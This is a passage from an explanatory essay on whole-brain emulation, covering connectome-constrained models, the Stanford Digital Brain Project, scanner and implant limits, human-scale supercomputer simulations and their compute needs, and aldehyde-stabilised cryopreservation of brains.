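In the two-neuron example, a wiring diagram might determine w and d. If A has no connection to B, directly or through other cells, then w = 0 and d = 1. If A has a synapse onto B and releases an excitatory transmitter, we can rule out the last two rows but not the first two.

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), three of the Google researchers behind ZAPBench, tested how far this reasoning extends to a larger circuit. They used a simulated zebrafish, so they knew the correct answer. Its circuit, which turns moving images into swimming, has 36 units whose activity the models had to predict. A language model wrote and revised hundreds of candidate programs, and the researchers kept those that predicted best. They trained the programs on three patterns of motion and held back a fourth.

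The best program's average error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but it did much worse on the fourth pattern. Its internal connections were also wrong. In the simulated fish, one group of units depends on signals from an earlier group, but the program relied mostly on the later group's own past activity.

The researchers then repeated the search with information about the circuit's layout, including which connections existed but not how strong they were or whether they were excitatory. The best program from the new search performed much better on the fourth pattern. It also recovered the correct signs and relative strengths of the connections, and its connection error was more than 30 times smaller.

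Forecasting contests can also rank the correct mechanism below a naive guess if they leave out something that drives the brain. When the researchers ran the true circuit without its visual input, its activity died away, and its error was larger than that of simply predicting the recent average. ZAPBench gives its models a description of the visual stimulus, but not of what the fish smelled or felt. Lueckmann and colleagues would instead identify the sensory neurons from the wiring, supply their recorded activity as input, and score models on the neurons further along.

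The simulated fish was an easy case, with 36 noiseless units, all recorded 1,000 times a second. In a real brain, many neurons go unrecorded. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied that problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of an artificial "teacher" network, which stood for the brain. The student had exactly the teacher's wiring but started with different values for the properties that a connectome does not show, such as how readily each neuron responds.

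The wiring alone was often not enough, because students could perform the teacher's task with different internal activity. But when the researchers also trained students on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the remaining neurons came to match the teacher's too. Their theory can also indicate which neurons are most informative to record.

This result is encouraging for large brains, where recording every neuron is impossible. But it comes from artificial networks with complete, error-free wiring, in which the student differs from the teacher only in its parameters. A real connectome has missing synapses, and some signals, such as the worm's neuropeptides, travel outside the wiring.

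### Simulations by definition, and how to test for more

The models trained on zebrafish and mouse recordings are simulations by Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, because they match outputs without reproducing their causes. They also meet almost none of Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria for a minimal brain emulation.

| Criterion | ZAPBench models | Mouse visual cortex model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all neurons | About 70% of the brain | About 0.1% of the brain (MICrONS mouse) |
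| Constrained by wiring | No | No |
| Distinguishes cell types | No | Not explicitly |
| Each neuron adds up inputs and fires | No | No |
| Timescale of spikes | About one frame a second | About six frames a second |

Accuracy on new stimuli is better evidence than accuracy on familiar ones, and Lueckmann and colleagues treat it as a strong sign that a model has found the right mechanism. But it doesn't guarantee this. The mouse model handles several new kinds of stimulus well, yet it has no connections between neurons to compare with the real ones. It has learned all or much of what the visual cortex computes from an image, and many different internal designs could have done the same.

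A perturbation experiment is a harder test of a model. Researchers would silence a neuron in the animal, remove the same neuron from the model, and compare the effects on the other neurons. Removing a neuron from the mouse model would not change the others, so the model would fail wherever the real neuron had any influence. The ZAPBench models that treat each neuron separately would fail for the same reason. A model with explicit connections could pass, and its errors would show which connections to correct. Haspel and colleagues want to collect this kind of data for the whole worm.

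Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues have already tried such a test in mice, in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. They fitted two kinds of network to neural recordings and compared how well each predicted the results of optogenetic experiments. One was a standard artificial network. The other had spiking neurons, with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells connected in a realistic pattern. Some of these biological features improved the predictions, both in simulated data and in real mice. This difference might not have been visible from how well each network fitted the original recordings.

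### Neurons that nobody can record

Modellers of a large brain will have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and molecules, a problem that Zanichelli and colleagues describe as unsolved.

One approach trains a model on the task its circuit is assumed to perform, instead of on neural recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a connectome-based network and trained it only to detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 studies, and the network later supplied Eon's visual activity.

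This is the best evidence so far that modellers can infer function from structure. The result may not extend to other circuits, because biologists already knew that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, and it is much harder to specify a task for a region that stores memories or regulates mood. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to only a few others, as is usual in brains.

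The other approach relies on molecular labels. Researchers would record neurons in a small animal, label their receptors and ion channels after the animal dies, and train a model to predict each neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules. They could then apply the model to unrecorded neurons. In the worm, however, the molecules of the neuron AFD wrongly suggested that it inhibits its partner. A useful model would have to learn such exceptions from examples of many kinds of neuron.

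The ZAPBench fish will allow a partial test. After the recording, the team imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. By early 2025, software had found about 190,000 cell bodies, including some that do not belong to neurons, and had provisionally matched about 45,000 cells to the recording. The wiring diagram was still unreleased in February 2026. Once it is available, modellers can hide the recordings of some neurons, predict them from the wiring and the remaining recordings, and compare the predictions with the hidden data. The test will include little molecular information, because the wiring diagram comes from electron microscopy.

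## Living people: scanners, implants and digital twins

Researchers use calcium imaging to film neurons in fish and mice, but they can't do this in people because it requires an added gene and a clear view of the tissue. They can measure a living human brain from outside the skull, which blurs the signals of thousands of neurons together, or with implanted electrodes, which reach very few neurons. Most of this work is done for medicine or basic neuroscience, so its contribution to emulation is incidental.

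### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced the largest plan of this kind on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026), the team intends to collect about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding it, but Stanford would not disclose the amount. Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that, nine days after the announcement, the team was still waiting for an ethics board to let it recruit participants.

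The approach resembles the one used to model the mouse visual cortex. Andreas Tolias, a MICrONS leader now at Stanford, calls his model of that region a digital twin, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten experimental campaigns, each adding another domain of mental function. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. They will do this in one type of scanner and then in another. The team will train a model across people, scanners and tasks, and measure how its accuracy grows with the amount of data. It will then test the model on conditions left out of training and on other groups' data, and compare it with simpler models. The team plans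 to make the data and models freely available to researchers.

The team first wants a model of brain function that other scientists can test and improve. Later it hopes to use the model to understand brain disorders, find meaningful differences between patients and try out treatments. Daniel Yamins, a professor of psychology and computer science on the project, told Chan that he wants to know where to perturb a diseased brain to make it healthy.

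The plan works out to 140 hours per person, or about nine waking days. Meta trained TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, or about 1.4 hours each. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds* reports that TRIBE v2 predicts activity at 70,000 points in the brain from video, sound and text. Its predictions matched the average response of a group better than most individual members' scans did. That is useful for studying a typical brain, but an average removes the differences that an emulation of one person would have to preserve. TRIBE v2 has a final layer fitted to each person, which can capture some of those differences. Stanford's model, with a hundred times as much data per person, could capture many more.

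Recording 14,000 hours of data at Stanford in five years will be demanding. It means about 11 hours every working day, which two scanners could manage if recruitment went smoothly and few sessions failed. An essay in The Transmitter points out that the first foundation models of the brain appeared in areas where shared data had matured over decades of work, whereas the Stanford team has to make its own recordings. Takuya Ito, a researcher at IBM, says in the company's *The brain in the machine* that the cost and difficulty of measuring brains are a central constraint on the field.

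### What the scanners measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in part of the brain become more active, extra blood flows there over the next few seconds. A method first described in 2022 seemed to detect neurons' signals directly, but Alan Jasanoff's laboratory found that the imaging process itself produced much of the signal, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Stanford's fMRI scanner has a magnetic field of 7 tesla, compared with 3 tesla for a standard research machine, and can resolve details of about a millimetre.

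The other instrument is a helmet for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the tiny magnetic fields that currents in neurons produce outside the head. Its sensors, called optically pumped magnetometers, let the wearer move more naturally than older MEG machines do. MEG tracks activity from one millisecond to the next but locates its source poorly. The fields are so weak that the sensors detect them only when many thousands of neurons are active together.

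| | 7-tesla fMRI | MEG helmet | What an emulation must reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Blood oxygen and flow | Magnetic fields outside the head | Voltage of each neuron |
| Detail in space | About 1 mm | Several millimetres to centimetres | One neuron |
| Detail in time | Seconds | About a millisecond | About a millisecond |

At the neuron density of the mapped sample from an epilepsy patient's temporal cortex, an fMRI voxel one millimetre wide would combine the effects of about 16,000 neurons, and a voxel two millimetres wide about 128,000. The blood response typically peaks around five seconds after the activity that caused it. If each neuron fires once a second, the smaller voxel produces about 80,000 spikes in that time. The delay is also a thousand times longer than the five-millisecond differences in spike timing that matter for plasticity.

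### The hope of seeing more than the scanners do

The Stanford team proposes that a model could be more detailed than the recordings used to train it. Under this "super-resolution modeling hypothesis", a model trained to match fMRI, MEG and rich behavioural data together would rival the detail of recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

Combining the data makes some sense, because MEG can rule out explanations of an fMRI signal that have the wrong timing, and fMRI can rule out explanations of a MEG signal that have the wrong location. Requiring a model to produce the person's answers as well would rule out more explanations. The combined data could plausibly reveal the activity of groups of neurons somewhat smaller than a voxel.

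The two scanners together cannot, however, show which individual neurons fired. Even if they could count exactly how many of the 16,000 neurons in a voxel fired in a given millisecond, which is far beyond them, a count of 160 would fit more than 10³⁸⁰ different sets of neurons. Behaviour and neighbouring voxels would rule out many of these sets, but, as in the much smaller two-neuron problem, training a model to match the totals would do little to pick out the right set from the rest.

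Researchers could test the hypothesis directly with electrodes. Edward Chang's laboratory can track hundreds of single neurons in people during brain surgery, according to UCSF Magazine's *Building a Silicon Brain*. If some of these patients also had fMRI and MEG scans, researchers could compare a model's predictions for individual neurons with the recordings. Stanford's outline of the project does not include such a comparison, although the outside datasets the project plans to use might allow one.

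### Doubts about prediction

When Stanford announced the project, The Transmitter reported that questions remained about whether it was feasible and scientifically useful. The question of usefulness applies to all models of this type. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) covers an exchange in *The Journal of Neuroscience* between Bing Brunton, who co-wrote the "digital sphinx" study, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault. They debate whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

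This matters in practice for Yamins's medical aim, because a model may predict how a brain responds to films and still be wrong about what happens when a doctor stimulates it. Stimulation puts the brain in states absent from the training data. In mice, researchers can check whether a model predicts the effects of stimulation correctly. In a talk quoted by The Sociable's *Dystopian mind-reading, brain control tech is not imminent* (2026), Surya Ganguli of Stanford described using AI and lasers to write patterns of activity into a mouse's brain and make the animal hallucinate a particular percept.

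Experimenters cannot aim lasers at chosen neurons throughout a human brain, but they can use magnetic pulses from outside the head or implanted electrodes, which affect many neurons at once. Doctors use the same tools for treatment, so a model that predicted only these coarse effects would be valuable to them. Predicting these effects correctly would be much weaker evidence that the model had the right connections between cells than predicting the effects of targeting chosen neurons.

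### Digital twins in the strict sense

"Digital twin" is a loose term for a model trained on many people. *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement*, a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, uses it more narrowly: a twin must represent one specific person and change as new measurements of that person's brain come in. In the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain*, Zhang says researchers should ask how much of an individual's living brain they can observe rather than how many cells they can simulate.

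Zhang and her colleagues therefore propose a "measurement-defined emulation scale", on which a twin's possible fidelity depends on how fine and complete the measurements are and whether researchers can repeat them as the brain changes. Fiala's scale in the 2008 roadmap ranks models by what they represent. A simulation with 86 billion spiking neurons would reach level 4 on Fiala's scale even if its builders had invented every connection, but it would score poorly on the measurement-defined scale as a copy of any person.

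Few existing medical twins meet the strict definition. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* cites a 2025 review of human digital twins across medicine, in which only 18 of 149 studies described models that were personalised, regularly updated and predictive. It also reports that the Warwick review classifies current brain twins as partial counterparts, which reproduce selected features without continuously tracking the brain. A macaque experiment came closer to the strict definition, with electrodes recording signals from the surface of the animals' brains and a model that updated itself in real time and distinguished waking from anaesthesia.

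In a *Nature Biomedical Engineering* study of ageing and dementia, an international team used ordinary scans to model the brains of 6,986 people in 16 countries, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*. Each model has 90 connected regions, and each region has one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. The team adjusted each model until its simulated fMRI signal resembled the person's own scan.

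The researchers compared personalised models with group models for 2,018 of the participants. Personalising improved the match by an average of 12%, and only 19 people's models did not improve. The researchers also checked the models against grey matter volume, which they had not used to fit them. Regions with more grey matter tended to have higher values for the parameters that govern excitability, with an average correlation of 0.27. This is decent evidence that the parameters reflect something biological, but the correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

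These models are causal, because activity in one region affects the others. But each region represents well over a hundred million neurons on average. That puts the models at level 3 of Fiala's scale, and they have no place to store a particular memory.

### Combining maps from different people

Zhang and colleagues do not expect anyone to map every synapse in a living person. They suggest combining three kinds of data. Electron microscopy would show the exact wiring of small pieces of tissue, statistical maps would estimate the cell types and usual circuits in larger areas, and MRI would show the overall anatomy of one individual's brain.

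This would probably make better medical models than MRI alone. But only the coarsest layer would describe the person's whole brain, which is a weakness for emulation. Electron microscopy requires fixed tissue, so the fine detail would have to come from dead donors or from small samples removed during surgery. The model would fill in the rest of the brain with connections typical of people in general.

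Typical connections may not be enough to emulate a particular person. Even roundworms of the same age differ in many of their synaptic connections, and in people such differences presumably hold much of what each person has learned. In the roadmap's terms, the combined model might eventually show species-typical activity, with some features of the individual's anatomy, but it would not be an individual emulation. Repeated scans would help to track ageing or disease but would not reveal which synapses had changed.

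### Implants

Electrodes inside the brain avoid the blurring. Trial participants usually have paralysis and want to operate a computer or speak again. By 2025, companies had tested several designs in people. Synchron's device has 16 electrodes and sits in a blood vessel, while Paradromics' has 421 and Neuralink's has 1,024. Precision Neuroscience also fits 1,024 electrodes on one film, but the film lies on the surface of the brain, where it mostly detects the combined activity of many cells. Some implanted electrodes can fail to work. In Neuralink's first volunteer, who received the device in January 2024, many of the threads that carry the electrodes pulled out of the tissue within weeks.

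Decoders can do a lot with few channels. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine* that they had placed 256 electrodes in the speech-related cortex of a man whose speech had become almost unintelligible because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Software learned to turn the activity into words as he tried to speak. It used a vocabulary of 125,000 words and identified about 97% of his words correctly. He used it in conversation for more than 248 hours, far longer than anyone at Stanford will spend in the scanners.

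This worked because the man was trying to say something specific and many neurons in that part of the cortex carry overlapping information about the movements of speech, so the decoder needed only a sample of them. It did not have to model how his brain chose the words, and it could not retrieve a thought he was not trying to say. The *Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, quoted in The Sociable, says that public claims about imminent breakthroughs in neuroscience are overhyped and that scientists understand how neural circuits work in only a few areas of the brain.

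An implant with 1,024 electrodes, each recording one neuron, would record about one in 84 million of the brain's neurons. If the number of recorded neurons then doubled every two years, it would take about 53 years to reach all 86 billion. Long before that, the electrodes would take up too much room in the brain, so implants in their present form cannot record a whole brain.

Implants could still record the spikes of human neurons during months of ordinary life, which no scanner can do. Modellers could use these recordings to check whether rules learned from mice also hold in people. Companies also have a reason to collect them. The Transmitter lists Neuralink with Meta and Stanford among the groups that released or began building foundation models of human or mouse brains in 2026. However, current implants mostly record from areas that control movement or speech, which are a poor sample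 of the whole brain.

### Rebuilding a person from records

Some people suggest that enough scans, speech and recorded behaviour could be used to reconstruct a person without mapping their synapses. They argue that because human brains are alike in most respects, a model trained on many people would already represent how a typical person sees, speaks and remembers, and an individual's records would only have to supply the differences. On this view, a person's character shows in everything they do, and a model that accurately predicted all their behaviour would capture whatever matters about them.

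The objection is that the records act as an information bottleneck. Let B be the details of someone's brain, R the records of that person, and M a model built from the records and general knowledge about people. The model can learn about B only through R, so

I(B; M) ≤ I(B; R),

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Better software can bring the left side closer to the right but cannot raise it above the right. If a memory has left no trace in the records, the model can only invent a substitute, as in the example of the diary.

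Brain scans would add little to the information that can be recorded about a living person. If a Stanford participant spent all 140 hours in the fMRI scanner, and it measured 1.2 million voxels once a second and obtained 10 bits from each reading, the scans would yield about 6 × 10¹² bits. That would add only about 3% to Sandberg and Bostrom's limit for a lifetime's record, so the total would still be about two bits per synapse. The true contribution would be far smaller, because neighbouring voxels and successive readings largely repeat each other.

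This calculation does not rule out reconstruction, because nobody knows how many bits distinguish one person from another, and the number could be much smaller than the number of synapses. Scans also contain information that behaviour does not, such as how someone's brain responds to a face they pretend not to recognise. The objection is strongest for particular memories. A memory affects a scan only when something activates it, and in nine waking days a person will recall very little of what they know. For general traits such as humour, opinions or manner of speaking, a reconstruction from records could become very convincing.

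By the roadmap's definitions, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that a model might one day imitate someone's memories, personality and behaviour well enough to serve as a "digital descendant". It could comfort relatives, answer questions about the person's work or give patients who have lost their speech a way to sound like themselves. Doctors might use a narrower version to predict how a patient would respond to a drug.

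The same model could harm the person it imitates. Fraudsters could use it to deceive the person's family. An advertiser or a political campaign could test thousands of messages on the model and send the person the most effective one. For this, the model would need to predict the person's reactions but not their memories. Relatives or hospitals might also treat the model's answers as the person's own wishes when the person can no longer speak.

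Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for brain mapping in Ed Boyden's laboratory, warned in the same article that people could give up their health or their agency for a digital model that is not really "them". For example, a patient who expected to live on as a digital model might refuse life-saving treatment.

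## Supercomputer simulations of brains that were never scanned

In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported running a model with 86 billion neurons, the usual estimate for a human brain. Nobody has mapped the synapses of a human brain, so the team's software had to generate them. Other groups build large models in the same way, to study disease or to test what supercomputers can do. None of these models copies a particular brain, but unlike wiring maps, they help to show whether today's hardware could run a human emulation if somebody had the data for one.

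### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, to build a digital rodent brain. The Swiss government paid most of the cost. In 2009 Markram said a detailed model of a human brain was possible within ten years.

The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram initially helped lead, started in 2013 with related goals. It was much broader than Blue Brain, with more than a hundred institutions working on computing, medical data and robotics as well as simulation. Schons gives its budget as roughly €1 billion over a decade, while a 2023 review in *Nature* put the final cost at about €600 million.

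Blue Brain's best-known result appeared in *Cell* in 2015, in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. The model represents about 0.3 mm³ of a young rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Markram's team had no wiring diagram of this tissue and generated one in four steps:

1. They traced and recorded a sample of neurons from many rats and sorted them into types.
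2. They filled a virtual block of cortex with copies of these neurons, in the proportions measured for each layer.
3. Software found every place where an axon passed close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse.
4. There were far too many such places, so the software deleted most of them until the statistics, such as the usual number of synapses between two connected cells, matched measurements.

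The model reproduced several published experiments without further tuning, which suggests that average wiring explains a good deal of how cortex behaves. But the model's specific connections were not those of any real rat. The method also relies mainly on how close cells are to each other, and the MICrONS researchers later found that proximity alone does not predict which neurons connect.

In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter objecting to the Human Brain Project's management and its narrow focus on simulation. Hundreds more signed it later. The letter came after the project's leaders had removed much of the cognitive neuroscience from the core plan. The signatories asked for an independent review and threatened to boycott the project. A mediation committee agreed with most of the criticism in 2015, and the project disbanded its three-person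 executive committee.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 and left behind EBRAINS, an online platform with brain atlases, data and simulation software. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex with 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses. A real hemisphere has about 2,300 times as many neurons.

Blue Brain ended in December 2024, and a non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, took over its models and software. Its published models include one of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the total in a rat's brain. Schons credits the project with useful tools and data but says that several of its goals proved harder than expected. Futurism's *Computer Brain* says the Human Brain Project "fell largely flat".

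### Point neurons and compartments

A point neuron, like those in Shiu and colleagues' fly model, has a single voltage. Blue Brain used multi-compartment neurons, which divide the cell into short segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. For segment i,

C dVᵢ/dt = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) − I_channels + I_synapses,

where C is the segment's capacitance, V is voltage and gᵢⱼ describes how easily current flows between neighbouring segments i and j. The last two terms are the current leaving through the segment's ion channels and the current entering through its synapses.

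A point neuron responds the same way wherever its synapses are, but in a real neuron their position can matter. Two inputs that arrive together on the same branch of a dendrite can set off a local spike there, while the same inputs on separate branches may not.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, an integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. A neuron with realistic ion channels takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand, even with one compartment. The table assumes 1,000 operations per compartment and leaves out the synapses.

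| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Operations per second for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | 4–40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ion channels, 1 compartment | 1,000 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Ion channels, 5 compartments | 5,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ion channels, 300 compartments | 300,000 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

Two to five compartments per neuron may be enough to capture how the dendrites and cell body interact in many situations, which would keep the extra computation manageable. If emulation needs hundreds of compartments per neuron, simulating the neurons alone could take 10,000 times as much computation as simulating point neurons.

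### Human-scale runs in China

The Fudan team, led by Jianfeng Feng, simulated integrate-and-fire neurons with up to 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Schons reports that the model ran 120 times slower than real time because of the connections between processors. The team started from MRI scans and adjusted the model until its simulated fMRI signal resembled a resting person's. The paper reports a high correlation between the two signals, but this is weak evidence because the team had fitted the model to the same kind of signal.

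*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer run by a different team, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model also has 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, but 100 trillion synapses. The team divided the brain into 19,968 voxels and distributed the neurons among them according to the amount of grey matter an MRI scan showed in each. Diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along bundles of fibres, supplied the probability that a neuron in one voxel connects to a neuron in another. Software then drew the individual connections, and their strengths and delays, at random.

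The synapses never change. The team left out plasticity because too little is known to set its parameters across a whole brain.

The computation took about 49 minutes, but the paper does not state how much brain activity was simulated, so the simulation's speed relative to real time is unknown. The paper offers little biological evidence. It shows the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels in a "normal" and an "epilepsy" condition and describes the second as less stable, without a statistical comparison to recordings from patients. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of such simulations and fMRI signals.

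### Mouse cortex on Fugaku

The Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated fewer neurons in more detail. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) describes their model of a whole mouse cortex, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has 86 regions, between nine and ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The neurons' properties and the connections between regions come from two Allen Institute databases, which combine measurements from many mice.

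Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each simulated neuron has hundreds of compartments. Simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes. A human brain has about 9,600 times as many neurons as the simulation. If the computation required grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human brain in this detail would take about 9,600 machines of that size, and each second of activity would still take up to 32 seconds to compute.

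The run simulated the cortex at rest, according to the Allen Institute. *Fugaku Supercomputer Powers Detailed Mouse Brain Simulation*, an unsigned summary, lists plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input among the missing features. Arkhipov called the result "a technical milestone", which seems right. The university's announcement does not compare the model's activity with recordings from a living mouse.

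### The plan for JUPITER

Researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany plan to combine models of smaller brain regions on JUPITER, a European supercomputer there. Futurism reports that they had already shown that a network the size of the human cortex could run on it. The paper apparently behind that report, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), only estimates that JUPITER could handle 20 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The largest network actually run in the study had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and it used 1,024 processors of an Italian machine.

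To estimate what larger networks would require, researchers had four processors build only their share of a much bigger network. This test measures how much memory each processor needs and how long construction takes. No neurons fire during the test, so it cannot show how fast the full network would run.

Their large network has purely random connections. They also ran a more realistic model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons, about 15 times slower than real time. They compared its spiking statistics with those produced by an earlier version of their own software. This comparison is good for finding programming errors, but it does not test whether the model resembles a macaque's cortex.

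| | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Speed against real time | What the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 120 times slower | Fit to fMRI |
| LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Not reported | Computing performance; a small sample of spikes |
| Fugaku (2025) | 9–10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 times slower | Computing performance |
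| JUPITER (estimate) | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Unknown | Memory and construction time, on another machine |

### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. The 2025 report's case of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ is near the bottom of that range. It allows 14 operations for each update of a synapse, with 100 trillion synapses updated every 0.1 milliseconds.

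An Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 14,000 of them could do the arithmetic. But the model also needs 3 to 5 petabytes of memory for the changing state of its neurons and synapses, and each H100 has 80 gigabytes. The last row of the table assumes the program reads all of this memory at every update, at the chip's advertised 3.35 terabytes a second.

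| Requirement for real time | Amount | H100 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second | 14,000 |
| Holding the state in memory | 3–5 petabytes | 37,500–62,500 |
| Reading the state every 0.1 ms | 3–5 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second | 9–15 million |

An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full memory once, which is 240 times the 0.1 milliseconds available. A cluster with just enough memory to hold the simulation would therefore run at least 240 times slower than real time, no matter how fast it does arithmetic.

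The brain model on LineShine achieved 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 1.1% of the combined peak of the machine's 18,432 nodes (about 2.2 × 10¹⁸). Delivering a spike means fetching data from scattered places in memory and doing very little arithmetic with each piece, so most of the machine's capacity went unused.

Communication between processors is also inefficient. A neuron's targets may be on thousands of processors, and each must receive its spikes in time. The average message on LineShine contained only 357 bytes, while network links approach full speed with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Feng and colleagues bundled messages that were going the same way. Signals in a brain take time to travel, so the team was also able to send many messages before the simulated signals were due. With these changes and better filtering, the program ran 59% to 262% faster than it did with standard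 communication methods.

Waiting for better chips may not help much. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a trend in which peak arithmetic speed triples every two years, while memory bandwidth grows 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips only 1.4-fold.

### What the lower estimates leave out

The largest potential reduction in computation comes from event-driven simulation, which updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fire once a second on average, each synapse needs one update a second instead of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to reduce the total computation by a few orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at once, and neurons with realistic ion channels still need continuous updates. Most software for graphics processors also lacks good support for the method.

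Their estimates leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulation and non-neuronal cells. They also assume that communication between chips does not slow the model down, but it did in the Fudan run.

CerebroSim can also save memory by discarding its synapses and regenerating them from a short formula whenever a neuron fires, which works because the synapses are random and never change. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation could not regenerate its synapses this way, because no short formula would recreate a real person's wiring, and learning would keep changing the synapses.

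Storing real wiring looks feasible, though. Identifying one target among 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so eight bytes per synapse would leave room for a rough strength and delay. At that size, 100 trillion synapses would take up 0.8 petabytes, and LineShine has about 13 petabytes of memory.

### Why none of these models is anyone's brain

The Chinese runs are good evidence that existing machines can hold a network with as many simple neurons as a human brain and pass spikes through it. CerebroSim also scaled efficiently, keeping 94% of the ideal speed-up when the team quadrupled the number of nodes. Together with the Fudan speed, this suggests that a human-scale model of point neurons could run slowly on existing machines. These results don't show that a more detailed model could. In May 2026 the Allen Institute wrote that emulating a human brain would need something like an entire data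 centre.

The software may be the most useful contribution to emulation. Feng and colleagues separated their communication code into libraries that other simulators can use. Golosio and colleagues' program still lacks efficient ways to load a complete connectome from a file and to create and remove synapses across many processors. These features are unnecessary for a random network with fixed connections but would matter a great deal for an emulation.

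The models contain very little information about any person. CerebroSim's 19,968 voxels have about 400 million possible pairs, so each connection probability represents an average of 250,000 synapses. Changing the random seed would generate a different set of 100 trillion synapses that fitted the scan equally well. At most one such set could match the scanned person's brain, and the scan can't identify it.

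The Chinese models meet Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria for neuron count and for simulating individual spikes, but not for an accurate wiring diagram. A faster computer would speed up the simulation without correcting its invented wiring.

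## Preserved human brains

A preserved brain contains one person's real wiring, unlike the supercomputer models, which have as many neurons as a human brain but invented wiring. Nobody can yet read the wiring of a preserved brain, so advocates of preservation would keep it cold for decades or centuries, for people with better tools to scan. Imaging one human brain with today's microscopes would take hundreds of thousands of instrument-years, so preservation is the only way people who are dying now could have their whole brains scanned.

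### Fixation, then cold storage

Neuroscientists fix brains with aldehydes, such as formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde, which bond proteins and other large molecules together. Fixation stops decay almost at once, but it was not designed to keep a whole brain intact for centuries. Cryonics organisations can store bodies and heads in liquid nitrogen indefinitely, but the antifreeze they use dehydrates and distorts the brain.

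In 2015 Aurelia Song (Robert McIntyre in publications of that time) and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy combined the two methods as aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, or ASC. It has five steps:

1. A surgeon connects pumps to the arteries and washes out the blood. In the original animal experiments, the pumps took over from the beating heart of an unconscious animal.
2. The pumps send glutaraldehyde through the same vessels. It reaches the cells through the capillaries and locks them in place, which kills the brain.
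3. Over several hours, the pumps add a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze. Fixed tissue doesn't decay in the meantime, so the concentration can rise slowly enough to avoid severe shrinkage.
4. Technicians cool the brain to −135 °C. It vitrifies, which means that it solidifies like glass without forming ice crystals.
5. Whoever wants to examine the brain warms it and washes out the cryoprotectant.

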